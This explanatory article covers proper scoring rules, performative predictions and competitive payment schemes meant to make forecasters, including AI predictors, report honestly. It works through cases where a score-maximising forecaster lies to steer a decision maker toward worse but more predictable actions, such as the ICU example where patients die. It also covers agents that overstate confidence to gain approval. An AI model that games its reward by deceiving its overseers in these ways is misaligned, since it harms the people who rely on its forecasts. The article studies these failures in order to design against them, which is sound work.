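# Zero-sum competition between forecasters: when it produces honest forecasts

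## Scoring rules, and forecasts that change what happens

Zero-sum competition is a way of rewarding forecasters for their predictions. A decision maker, called the principal in the literature, asks two or more forecasters, who may be people or AI systems, for the probabilities of different outcomes under each available action. The principal uses the answers to choose an action, sees what happens, and scores each forecaster on how much better or worse it predicted than its rivals. This is meant to remove a conflict of interest. A forecaster that scores higher when outcomes are easy to predict has a reason to steer the principal towards actions with predictable outcomes, including bad ones. The idea combines game theory with the statistics of scoring forecasts, which began in meteorology. Much of the recent interest comes from research on AI safety.

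### How to score a probability

An outcome is one item on a list of possibilities of which exactly one will happen, such as rain or no rain tomorrow. A probability forecast gives each outcome a number, and the numbers add up to one. A scoring rule is a formula, announced in advance, that turns the forecast and the eventual outcome into a payment. Write p for the forecast probability of rain. The two most common rules are then:

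- **Logarithmic:** the forecaster receives ln p if it rains and ln(1 − p) if it stays dry.
- **Quadratic, or Brier:** the forecaster receives −(1 − p)² if it rains and −p² if it stays dry.

Both scores are zero at best, and higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) warn in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that most recent papers reverse the sign and treat scores as penalties to minimise. Brier proposed the quadratic rule in 1950, looking for a formula that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The logarithmic rule goes back at least to Good in 1952.

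Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 25 per cent. If it reports p, its expected logarithmic score is

0.25 ln p + 0.75 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression is 0.25/p − 0.75/(1 − p), which is positive below p = 0.25, zero there and negative above. The honest report therefore has the highest expected score, −0.562, compared with −0.693 for a report of 50 per cent and −0.655 for a report of 10 per cent. Honesty is also best for any other belief q, since the slope is zero only at p = q. A rule is proper if an honest report maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The logarithmic and quadratic rules are both strictly proper.

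Many sensible-looking scoring rules can pay more for a dishonest forecast than an honest one. Suppose we pay a forecaster the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it believes the chance of rain is 25 per cent, reporting that belief earns 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625 on average, while reporting no chance of rain earns 0.75. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, classify this linear score as improper despite its intuitive appeal.

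The expected score that a forecaster loses by reporting p when the true distribution is q is the divergence between the two. In the rain example, a report of 50 per cent has a divergence of 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131 under the logarithmic rule, where the quantity goes by the name of Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under the quadratic rule it is just (p − q)², here 0.0625. Under a strictly proper rule the divergence is zero for an honest report and positive for every other. So any expected score splits into two parts:

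expected score = (what an honest report would earn) − (divergence).

### Why predictable events pay better

The first of those parts depends on the event. Even a perfectly honest forecaster does better on some events than on others:

| True probability of the event | Honest logarithmic score | Honest quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.250 |
| 25% | −0.562 | −0.188 |
| 10% | −0.325 | −0.090 |
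| 1% | −0.056 | −0.010 |

This does no harm as long as the forecaster cannot influence the event, because it can then change only the divergence. The early theorists knew they were relying on this condition. McCarthy (1956) explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor its client could influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes that passage and then drops the assumption. A forecaster that can influence the event can also raise its score by making the event more predictable.

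No strictly proper scoring rule can give honest forecasts the same expected score at every probability. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a rule is strictly proper only if the expected score for honesty, plotted against the true probability, is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upward throughout and has no flat stretch. A designer can tilt the curve so that the forecaster gains from making one particular outcome likelier, but cannot remove the incentive to influence the event. If the rule treats the two outcomes alike, the forecaster always prefers the event whose probability is further from 50%, as Treutlein and Hudson show in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum post that preceded a fuller paper in 2023.

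### Forecasts that move their own outcomes

A performative prediction is a prediction that affects the outcome it is about. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the name in a 2020 machine-learning paper, but the problem is much older. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces it to a debate that Morgenstern opened in 1928 over whether anyone can predict social events at all once the prediction is public.

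The fuller paper is by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They let a function f describe the forecaster's influence: if it reports p, the true probability becomes f(p). An honest report is then a fixed point, a p for which f(p) = p. Their example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while depositors read the paper. They choose

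f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Each of these forecasts comes true if the paper prints it.

Under the logarithmic rule, this formula gives honest reports of 10 and 90 per cent the same expected score, −0.325, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the one that leaves the bank fairly safe. The forecaster does best by reporting about 97 per cent, for an expected score of −0.252. That report helps to cause a run and also overstates its chance, which is then about 94 per cent.

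The overstatement in the example is typical. The divergence is smallest at an honest report, so a slight exaggeration loses almost no accuracy but already affects how predictable the event is. These two effects balance exactly at an honest report only by coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if f is drawn from a suitably smooth random distribution, the probability that the best report is also a fixed point (leaving aside reports that give some outcome zero probability) is zero. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that proper rules can reward manipulation of a yes-or-no event.

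Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes each. Under the quadratic rule, the best report was on average 0.10 from the true distribution, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. Because these are toy worlds, the figure indicates little about how much influence a real forecast has. The paper's results on reducing the error carry over better to real forecasts. With two outcomes, a principal who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can design a rule that makes the error as small as desired, but the stakes must then be exponentially larger at some probabilities than at others. With three outcomes, no proper rule can achieve this. Another remedy is to change the training so that each step holds the outcome distribution constant and moves the forecast towards it. Under suitable conditions the forecast settles on a fixed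 point, though which one depends on where it started.

### The hospital

Sometimes there is no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast mortality is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, mortality is 90 per cent without the extra care and 20 per cent with it. A forecast of 90 per cent is far too high because it triggers the care, and a forecast of 20 per cent is far too low because it does not. Gradient descent, the usual method of training by small corrections, would push the forecast up whenever it was below the threshold and down whenever it was above, and would never converge.

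Now suppose the forecaster picks whichever number has the highest expected score. For any report p up to 70 per cent the patient gets no extra care, and the logarithmic score is

0.9 ln p + 0.1 ln(1 − p).

This rises all the way to p = 0.9, so the best value in the permitted range is its upper end, 0.70, which earns −0.441. Above 70 per cent the patient gets the care and the score becomes

0.2 ln p + 0.8 ln(1 − p),

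which falls throughout that range and never gets above −1.035. The best forecast is therefore exactly 70 per cent, the highest number that does not trigger treatment. Nine patients in ten die. The quadratic rule leads to the same report.

The natural fix is to ask for two conditional forecasts, one for mortality without extra care and one for mortality with it. If the forecast affects the patient only through the choice of treatment, these probabilities are 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it, whatever the forecaster reports. Boeken and colleagues prove that exactly one correct conditional forecast exists in such cases. The hospital can then drop its threshold and choose the treatment with the lower forecast mortality.

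The hospital can score only the forecast for the option it chooses. If the forecaster reports honestly, the patient gets care, and the forecaster scores −0.500 for predicting a 20 per cent risk of death. If it instead reports a 90 per cent risk without care and 95 per cent with it, care looks harmful and the hospital withholds it. The forecaster then scores −0.325 for an accurate forecast of 90 per cent, and seventy more patients in every hundred die. An audit of the records would show perfect calibration, because the false forecast was for care that nobody received.

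Whether the forecaster lies depends on numbers that have nothing to do with the patients' interests. If extra care cut mortality to 5 per cent, an honest forecast would score −0.199, higher than the lie, and the conflict would disappear. The principal cannot rely on such luck. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike removes the problem for a single forecaster.

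### Why the question arose for AI

One proposal for making very capable AI systems safer is to have them answer questions but never act. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed such systems in 2012 under the name oracle AI. The weakness of this proposal, as the hospital example shows, is that a system that only predicts can still influence what happens through the people who act on its predictions.

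Scoring rules are also the training objective of many such systems. The standard loss for training language models is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 7,076 questions about news events, using a proper score of its stated probability as the reward. The events had already happened, so the forecasts could not affect them. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes agents that train daily on live questions, with the negative quadratic loss as the reward. These agents make their forecasts before the outcomes occur, so the forecasts could influence the outcomes if anybody acts on them.

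It is fair to doubt that a model would learn to exploit this. Ordinary training adjusts a model towards what happened and does not calculate how the prediction changed events. Hudson gives four routes by which a model could nonetheless come to choose predictions for their effects:

1. The model carries out a search, by design or because it learned to, and picks the prediction with the highest expected score.
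2. Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as training that keeps the best performers of a population, or competition in the market.
3. A model that trained only on historical data generalises in an unintended way once its predictions can affect outcomes.
4. Developers build powerful models by some method that does not rely on gradient updates at all.

Some researchers would rather close these routes than redesign the payments. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training on a fixed dataset and forbidding any signal from the consequences of deployed predictions, even when choosing between saved versions of the model. This blocks the second route directly. For the first and third, they argue probabilistically that dangerous predictors are rare and that training will not concentrate on them. They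 defend the assumptions about training behind this argument but have not tested them on a working system. When several forecasts would each come true if announced, their design uses explicit, audited criteria outside the predictor to choose between them. Heitzig objects to leaving any such choice open and would have the system report a range of probabilities that a rule fixes in advance.

Hudson's own answer assumes the worst case, in which the forecaster does pursue its score, and adds a second forecaster. It uses the game-theory concept of a zero-sum game, in which the players' gains and losses always add up to zero. In a poker game among friends, for example, no hand changes the total amount of money at the table. Forecasters play a zero-sum game if the principal rewards each one only for the margin by which it beats the others.

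A set of reports, one from each forecaster, is an equilibrium if no forecaster could gain by changing only its own report. A game can have several equilibria, and some of them may involve dishonest reports. A proof that honest reporting is an equilibrium therefore does not show that the forecasters will report honestly.

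## Deciding whether one forecaster is enough

Using a second forecaster requires more assumptions, chiefly that both forecasters know the same things. A principal should therefore check first whether a different payment scheme could make a single forecaster honest. Several such schemes exist, and their cost ranges from trivial to prohibitive depending on the decision.

### The running example

Othman and Sandholm devised a small example that later papers have kept using. A principal must choose between two actions, each of which either succeeds or fails. Action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25, but only the forecaster knows these probabilities. The principal asks for both and takes the action with the higher reported chance of success. Othman and Sandholm call this the max rule. The principal then sees whether that action succeeds and pays the forecaster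 the logarithmic score of its forecast for that action.

Here are three reports that the forecaster might make:

| Report for action 1 | Report for action 2 | Principal takes | True chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | action 1 | 50% | −0.693 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | action 2 | 25% | −0.562 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | action 2 | 25% | −0.703 |

The first report is honest. The second, which Hudson also uses, is a lie that gains the forecaster 0.131 and halves the principal's chance of success. As in the hospital example, the false forecast concerns an action that nobody takes, so no outcome can show that it was false. Any other figure below 0.25 would have worked equally well.

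The third report exaggerates action 2's prospects, which leads the principal to choose it. The forecaster loses more than it gains from this, because taking action 2 tests the exaggeration. With one forecaster, then, the danger is false pessimism about good actions, which carries no penalty.

### What Othman and Sandholm proved

The quadratic rule has the same fault. Boeken and colleagues apply it to the example and find that the lie raises the expected score from −0.25 to about −0.19. More generally, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper when the principal uses the max rule.

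A scoring rule is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the payment. The logarithmic and quadratic rules are both symmetric. Under either rule, a forecaster who gave 80 per cent to the outcome that occurred earns the same whether the action succeeded or failed.

Quasi-strictly proper is a weaker standard than strictly proper. No payment can meet the stricter standard here, because no payment can reward accuracy about an action that the principal never takes. Hudson's version of the weaker standard requires that complete honesty be among the forecaster's best reports. It also requires that every best report lead the principal to the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and be accurate about that action. The forecaster may still say false things about the other actions, provided that it gains nothing by doing so.

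Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, corrected the original definition to allow for ties. Suppose both actions succeed with probability 0.5 and the forecaster reports 0.4 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The principal takes the second action and loses nothing, and the forecaster earns what an honest report would have earned them. Under Othman and Sandholm's wording, this harmless report would disqualify even the scoring rule they recommend. Chen and Kash require accuracy only about actions that the report leads the principal to take.

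The case with two outcomes shows why the theorem holds. Write G(p) for the expected score of an honest forecast about an action that succeeds with probability p. The forecaster can get the principal to take any action by understating the other actions' chances of success, which doesn't lower its score, so it will steer the principal to the action with the highest G. Honesty is then safe only if G rises with p. But under a symmetric, strictly proper rule, G is lowest at 0.5, because honest forecasts of more predictable events have higher expected scores. The lie in the running example therefore raises the forecaster's expected score under every such rule.

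Two obvious repairs fail. The first is to let the payment depend on the forecasts for actions not taken. Boeken and colleagues, generalising another of Othman and Sandholm's results, show that under a proper payment those forecasts can affect the payment only through the choice of action. The second is to pay a fixed bonus whenever the principal takes action 1. A bonus above 0.131 would stop the lie in this example, but the principal does not know which action is better, and if the two probabilities were swapped, the same bonus would make lying more attractive.

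Some asymmetric rules avoid this problem. Othman and Sandholm's rule gives a score of 2p − p² if the action succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is the forecast for the action taken. This is the quadratic rule with one extra unit for success. An honest forecast has an expected score of p², which rises from 0 to 1 as p does. In the running example, the expected score is 0.25 for honesty and 0.0625 for the lie. One unit is the smallest bonus that works for every pair of probabilities. No finite bonus works for the logarithmic rule, because the gain from predictability becomes too steep as p approaches zero.

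This is nearly a complete solution when there are two outcomes, because the principal only has to say which one it wants. Problems arise when there are many outcomes, because the principal then has to say how much it values each one.

### Taking every action some of the time

Another approach is to give every forecast some chance of being tested. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), the principal chooses its action at random, with probabilities that may depend heavily on the forecasts but must never be zero. The principal then divides the score by the probability with which it chose that action.

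Write π(a) for the probability of taking action a, and s(a) for the expected score of the forecast for a if the principal takes it. The forecaster's expected payment, summed over the actions, is

Σ π(a) × s(a)/π(a) = Σ s(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster's expected payment is the same as if the principal could take every action at once and score every forecast. The forecaster's reports can still change the probabilities, but the probabilities no longer affect its expected payment, and each s(a) is highest for an honest forecast. Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will prepare evenly for all the questions if any of them might be marked and the rarely marked ones count for correspondingly more.

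Suppose the principal in the running example takes the action with the better forecast 99 times in 100 and the other action once. An honest forecaster expects a score of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. If it reports 0.20 for action 1, the first term falls to −0.916 and the total to −1.479, so lying no longer improves its expected score. The division is essential because, with the same random choice and undivided scores, the forecaster would expect −0.566 from lying and −0.692 from honesty.

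The harm to the principal depends on how bad the worse action is. In the example, the chance of success falls only from 50 to 49.75 per cent. But if action 2 were a treatment that usually kills the patient, a doctor who made this decision every week would have to give that treatment about once every two years, knowing it was the wrong one.

A smaller probability reduces this harm but makes the payments more variable. At one in a hundred, an honest forecaster receives about −0.70 in almost every round. When action 2 is drawn, it receives −29 if the action fails and −139 if it succeeds. The lie lowers a forecaster's average payment by 0.223 per round, and it takes about 1,070 rounds for the chance variation in that average to shrink to the same size. If the principal takes action 2 ten times less often, the number of rounds grows about tenfold. Hudson makes the same point about machine learning,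 where arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

The forecaster must also believe that the principal will follow the draw. If it expects the principal to ignore any draw that selects a terrible action, the real probability of that action is zero, and the forecaster can again lie about it without penalty. Hudson doubts that human decision makers can commit to taking sufficiently bad actions, or that they know the exact probabilities with which they would take them. Chen and colleagues note that the principal can read the forecasts before choosing the probabilities, which can take any values above zero. The forecaster only has to expect that its score will be divided by the probability the principal actually used for the action taken.

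No formula avoids the random choice if the principal wants strict honesty about every action. Suppose two forecasters disagree only about an action the principal will never take. Any given report has the same expected payment for both, so the same report is best for both, and it cannot match both beliefs. Chen and colleagues find exceptions for a single forecaster, in which some reports give an action zero probability of being taken. However, every such report has others arbitrarily close to it that give every action a positive probability, and they think the exceptions are unlikely to be useful. A principal that doesn't need strict honesty about every action can randomise over only the actions it would be willing to take.

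### Paying for results

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the choice of action deterministic and change the forecaster's incentives. The forecaster recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and the principal follows the recommendation. The principal then pays the forecaster according to the principal's utility, a number that measures how good the outcome was for the principal.

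The simplest version gives the forecaster a fixed share of the result. Suppose success is worth 1 to the principal and failure 0, and the share is a tenth. The forecaster expects 0.05 from recommending action 1 and 0.025 from action 2, so it recommends action 1.

A fixed share gives the forecaster no reason to predict anything accurately. Oesterheld and Conitzer get a prediction out of it by selling shares at rising prices. Each share pays the value of the result, and the prices climb from 0 to 1 in tiny steps. A forecaster that expects action 1 to be worth 0.5 buys every share that costs less than 0.5 and then stops, because the next one would cost more than it is worth. The stopping point reveals the expected utility. If the forecaster stops at r and the result turns out to be worth u, its profit is

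r × u − r²/2.

In the running example, the expected profit is 0.125 with action 1 and 0.031 with action 2. The formula is half of Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule, so that rule is also a sale of shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, except in degenerate cases, every proper payment of this kind amounts to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the principal's project.

These payments give the forecaster a strict reason to be honest only about which action is best and what its expected utility is. That is enough to determine the probability of each outcome when there are two outcomes, but not when there are three. Suppose results can be worth 0, 0.5 or 1. A forecast that the middle result is certain and a forecast of an even chance of the best and the worst both have an expected utility of 0.5, so they earn the same. A patient could learn the average benefit of an operation this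 way but not the risk of dying. Chen and Kash had already extended the asymmetric rule to any number of outcomes and called the result quasi-strictly proper, but this pair of forecasts shows that it is not quasi-strictly proper once there are three.

The limit arises because some actions have more predictable outcomes than others. If the principal adds a reward for getting the rest of the distribution right, the forecaster will recommend the actions on which that reward is easier to earn. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which the best action spreads its probability evenly over several outcomes, while a worse action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under the quadratic rule alone, the forecaster always recommends the worse action.

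Chen and colleagues prove that payment for results can secure the right recommendation only if a convex function of the outcome distribution can represent the principal's preferences. Expected utility meets this condition. The condition fails when, for example, a doctor with one organ and two equally needy patients would rather toss a coin than favour either.

Hudson objects that the principal has to specify its utility function, which is often difficult. Anyone who could write down what they wanted could also train an AI system to pursue it directly, and would need forecasts less. Oesterheld disagrees that the principal has to write anything down. The forecaster can describe the consequences of every action, and the principal can choose among them by its own judgement, then rate only the outcome that occurred. Oesterheld adds that competition may demand more of the principal, because it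 must compare whole probability distributions over possible futures. These distributions are enormous, and a forecaster might look for actions whose distributions merely look good.

Oesterheld seems right that the principal doesn't need to state a utility function in advance. Even selling shares works if the forecaster predicts the rating the principal will give. But this doesn't answer Hudson's other objection, that some outcomes change what the principal wants or its ability to report honestly. A forecaster rewarded according to the principal's ratings gains from any action that raises them, including one that leaves the principal deceived, addicted or afraid to complain, whereas a score for accuracy doesn't depend on how much the principal likes the outcome.

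### Separating accuracy from predictability

In October 2025 Boeken and colleagues offered two further remedies. They assume what they call forecast-invariance, which means that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action the principal takes. They concede that this may be hard to justify in practice. For example, a gloomy forecast for a treatment might discourage a patient even if the doctor goes ahead with it.

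Even under this assumption, ordinary scores can fail more badly than in the running example. Boeken and colleagues allow people to respond to forecasts in any way. For example, drivers might use a predictable road only if the forecaster makes one particular false claim about it. If the claim is not too far from the truth, the forecaster gains by making it, and then even the forecast that gets tested is wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary score, computed from the forecast for the chosen action and its outcome, can rule out such cases.

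Their first remedy applies when the principal takes the action with the highest expected utility and knows that any two actions differ in expected utility by more than some amount Δ. It then pays

utility + Δ × accuracy score,

with both the utility and the accuracy score on a scale from 0 to 1. In the running example the actions differ by 0.25, so the principal can set Δ to 0.2. It can use the quadratic rule, raised by one unit to fit the scale. Honesty then earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. The lie earns 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41. Accuracy can never bring in more than 0.2, which is too little to make up for choosing the worse action.

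The forecaster now has a strict incentive to report the whole distribution for the action taken. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that this is impossible in general, but the two results are compatible. Their result covers payments that must work whatever the forecaster believes, and the new payment can fail when two actions are almost equally good. Suppose action A gives an even chance of results worth 0 and 1, and action B always gives a result worth 0.48. With Δ still at 0.2, the forecaster earns 0.65 from A and 0.68 from B, so it steers the principal to B, although A is better on average.

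However, the forecaster will never sacrifice more than Δ of the principal's utility, because it cannot earn more than Δ from accuracy. A principal that does not know the gap between its actions can therefore keep the loss small by picking a small Δ, though this shrinks the reward for accuracy in the same proportion. The payment still depends on the principal's ratings, so Hudson's second objection applies to it too.

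The other remedy uses no utilities. The principal would like to charge the forecaster for the divergence alone, since the rest of the expected score is what rewards predictability. A single outcome does not reveal the divergence, but repeated outcomes under the same forecast allow an estimate. For an action that succeeds or fails, and that the principal has taken n times, the estimate is

(observed rate − forecast)² − observed rate × (1 − observed rate)/(n − 1).

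The first term alone would be too large on average, because chance moves the observed rate away from the true one. The second term corrects for this exactly. Suppose the principal takes action 1 twice. The honest forecast of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.25 if both attempts end the same way and −0.25 if they differ. These are equally likely, so the average is zero, which is the correct divergence for an honest forecast. For a forecast of 0.2, the average is 0.09, which is the true divergence, (0.5 − 0.2)². Two attempts are therefore enough to make honest forecasting the best strategy on average, although the individual estimates are very noisy.

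If the forecaster in the running example is honest, the principal takes action 1 and the expected charge is zero. If the forecaster lies about action 1, the principal takes action 2, for which the forecast is accurate, so the expected charge is still zero. The forecaster no longer has a reason to steer the principal towards action 2, but it has no reason to avoid doing so either. Boeken and colleagues guarantee only that the best reports are accurate about the actions the principal takes. To get strict honesty about every action, the principal must again sometimes take each one. The advantage over Chen and colleagues' scheme is that the principal doesn't need to know the probabilities with which it takes them.

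The method needs at least two comparable cases for every action taken, all under the same forecast. A hospital has such cases, but a company deciding whether to merge with a rival does not.

### When competition is worth having

All these payments, like competition, rely on the forecaster caring only about its score. A principal should check this first, since a forecaster with its own stake in the decision can defeat any of them. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study AI agents that state their confidence in a plan and gain if a supervisor approves it. If the chance of approval equals the stated confidence, and the agent values approval a fifth as much as it weights the quadratic score, it does best to overstate its confidence by ten percentage points. Random choice with corrected scores cannot fix this, because the stake is not part of the payment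 the principal designs.

If the forecaster has no such stake, the principal can ask four questions. One forecaster is enough if the answer to any of them is yes.

1. Will the decision be the same whatever the forecaster reports? A shop that has already ordered its stock can pay for a sales forecast with any strictly proper rule.
2. Do only two outcomes matter, and is it clear which is better? The quadratic rule with a one-unit bonus for success then secures the better action and its true probability. The running example is itself such a case, so its principal could manage without a second forecaster.
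3. Can the principal afford to take every action now and then, and does it decide often enough for the noise to average out? A website choosing between page layouts can usually say yes.
4. Would the best action and its expected utility be all that the principal needs, and is it content to pay according to its own rating of the result? A company that offers a consultant a share of the profit has answered yes to both.

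A government choosing how to contain an epidemic would answer no to each of these questions. Its choice depends on the forecasts, and many outcomes matter. It cannot adopt a disastrous policy once in a hundred epidemics to keep its advisers honest. It needs to know the risk of the worst case as well as the average, and its own judgment of how things went would be a poor basis for paying its advisers.

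Zero-sum competition is designed for decisions like this one. Adding a second forecaster makes it possible to learn the best action and the full distribution of its outcomes without running dangerous experiments or paying forecasters to please the principal. But the proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities for every action. If the second forecaster knows much less than the first, the government may do better to keep one forecaster and pay it for results, or to keep both and pay one for its recommendation and the other for its forecast.

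## Paying each forecaster for beating the others

Competitive payments are easiest to understand when no decision depends on the forecasts, as with tomorrow's rain. Several forecasters report a probability at the same time. After the outcome, the principal gives each of them its relative score, which is its own score minus the average score of the others:

relative score of i = s(rᵢ, x) − [sum of s(rⱼ, x) over the other forecasters] / (n − 1).

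Here n is the number of forecasters, rᵢ is forecaster i's report, x is the outcome and s is any strictly proper scoring rule. The relative scores sum to zero because each forecaster's score is added once to their own relative score, and 1/(n − 1) of it is subtracted from the relative score of each of the n − 1 others.

Suppose three forecasters report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the principal scores each report r as 1 − (r − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is the quadratic rule plus 1, which keeps every score between 0 and 1.

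| Report | Score if it happens | Relative score | Score if it doesn't | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.315 | 0.19 | −0.585 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | +0.09 | 0.64 | +0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.405 | 0.91 | +0.495 |

A forecaster's own report appears only in the first term of the formula and cannot change the others' scores. The report that maximises its expected score therefore also maximises its expected relative score, whatever the others report. If the middle forecaster believes 0.6, it expects a relative score of 0.09 from reporting 0.6 and 0.08 from reporting 0.7. The difference of 0.01 is the divergence between its belief and its report, and it would lose the same amount if it were the only forecaster.

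The subtraction also removes the reward for predictability. What an honest report would earn depends only on the event, so it is the same for everyone and cancels, which leaves only the divergences:

expected relative score = (average divergence of the others) − (own divergence).

Boeken and colleagues needed at least two comparable cases to penalize a forecaster only for its divergence, but one case is enough when the forecaster has a rival. The forecaster then also gains from events that its rivals misjudge, which is harmless here but weakens the guarantee once the reports guide a decision.

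### Wagers and false identities

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) introduced this payment in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. They intended it for bets among several people and for surveys whose organiser wants honest answers on a fixed budget.

Forecasters have a reason to misreport if the organiser simply divides a fixed pot in proportion to their scores, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. The total of the scores differs between outcomes, so forecasters shift their reports towards the less likely one. For example, suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a probability of 0.9, and one of them reports 0.9. The other expects half the pot from also reporting 0.9, but 50.9 per cent from reporting 0.8.

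Kilgour and Gerchak's payment has its own weakness in that a forecaster can gain by entering twice. In the example, the forecaster who believes 0.9 expects 0.225 from one entry, but 0.30 in total from entering the same forecast under two names, because the second entry in effect doubles its stake.

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008) closed this loophole in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*. In their scheme, weighted-score wagering, each player puts down a sum of money along with its forecast. Its profit or loss is then

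wager × (own score − average score of all players, weighted by their wagers).

If scores lie between 0 and 1, no forecaster can win or lose more than they wagered. If the three forecasters wager one unit each and the event happens, they receive +0.21, +0.06 and −0.27, which is two-thirds of their relative scores. A forecaster who splits their unit between two names now gains nothing, because each name receives half the payment. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) builds on the same scheme for language models.

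Lambert and colleagues also showed that there is little choice about the formula. They started from a list of properties that an organiser might want:

- The payments balance, so the organiser neither makes nor loses money.
- Only reports and wagers matter, and not who made them.
- Honesty is strictly best for each player, whatever the others do.
- If a player changes its report in a way that raises its own expected payment, nobody else's expected payment rises. They call this normality.
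- Splitting or merging identities changes nothing.

Among payment rules that vary smoothly with the reports, weighted-score wagering is the only one with all five properties. Without wagers or the condition on identities, the first four properties allow only the relative score. Under weighted-score wagering, a player who reports its belief also never expects to lose, according to that belief, and larger wagers magnify expected gains and losses.

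The proof relies on normality. An honest report maximizes a player's own expected payment and minimizes everyone else's, so a tiny change in the report has no first-order effect on anyone's expected payment. Since this is true whatever the other players report, the effect of one player's report cannot depend on another's. Each payment must therefore be a sum of separate terms, one for each report. The terms are the same for everyone because players are treated alike, and the weight on each rival must be 1/(n − 1) because the budget balances.

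The organiser can still choose the scoring rule. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) also require that a forecast always earn more on average the fewer percentage points it is from the true probability, and only the quadratic rule meets this requirement.

### When beliefs respond to other people's bets

These results assume that beliefs are immutable, meaning that players would not change their minds if they learned what the others had bet. This is a strange assumption for experts, who usually think that other experts have useful information.

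If the stakes are fixed and equal, honest reporting is best even without this assumption. Witkowski and colleagues prove that this holds even for a forecaster who thinks its rivals are better informed, since its report still cannot affect their scores. The result depends on rivals' reports entering only by subtraction. Suppose the principal instead multiplied a forecaster's score by its rival's report. If the rival always knows the outcome, the forecaster is paid only when the event happens, so it should report 100 per cent whatever it believes.

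When players choose their own stakes, a player's best report can differ slightly from their honest forecast. Lambert and colleagues' 2014 paper gives an example with three players and an event that is equally likely to happen or not. The first player knows only those odds and bets for fun. The second always knows the outcome. The third sometimes learns that the event won't happen, and bets only then. A large pot therefore suggests that the event won't happen. Because the first player's forecast counts for slightly more when the pot is large, that player does best to report 49.4 per cent instead of 50. This bias shrinks at least as fast as the number of players grows, so it seems minor in a large betting pool.

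### Why a forecaster might stay away

A more serious problem is that less informed forecasters have reason not to take part. Suppose one forecaster knows how a coin landed and another doesn't. The second can do no better than report 50 per cent, which scores 0.75, while the first scores 1. The second is certain to lose 0.25, so it should refuse to play, which leaves the informed forecaster without an opponent. In a larger group, the least informed member leaves, and then the next least informed has the same reason to leave.

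Milgrom and Stokey gave the general argument, known as the no-trade theorem, in 1982. If everyone starts with the same beliefs, updates them rationally and knows that the others do too, then a person's willingness to bet is evidence that they know something the others don't, so nobody should accept the bet. People bet anyway because they are overconfident, start with different beliefs or enjoy betting.

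Forecasters who all know the same things have a different reason to stay away. If they all report honestly, every relative score is zero, so even a little expense or effort is enough to deter them from taking part. The proof for decisions assumes this case. A forecaster who does take part has as much reason to do research as under an ordinary score, because a better forecast raises its own score by the same amount. However, it cannot expect to be paid for research that everyone else has also done.

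The simplest remedy is to pay each forecaster a fixed fee whatever it reports, which doesn't change the incentive for honesty. The payments no longer sum to zero, but their sum is still constant, so one forecaster's gain is still another's loss. With scores between 0 and 1, a fee of one unit each guarantees that nobody loses money, but it also attracts people who know nothing. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the principal add a lump sum to the pot, small enough that poorly informed forecasters still expect to lose money.

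They also suggest that the principal enter the game with its own forecast and deposit. Forecasters can then win the principal's money only by being more accurate than the principal. This screens out ignorant forecasters more effectively, but the total paid to the forecasters now depends on how wrong the principal was, so they share an interest in questions that the principal misjudges. A fixed fee avoids giving them this shared interest.

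### Prizes for the winner

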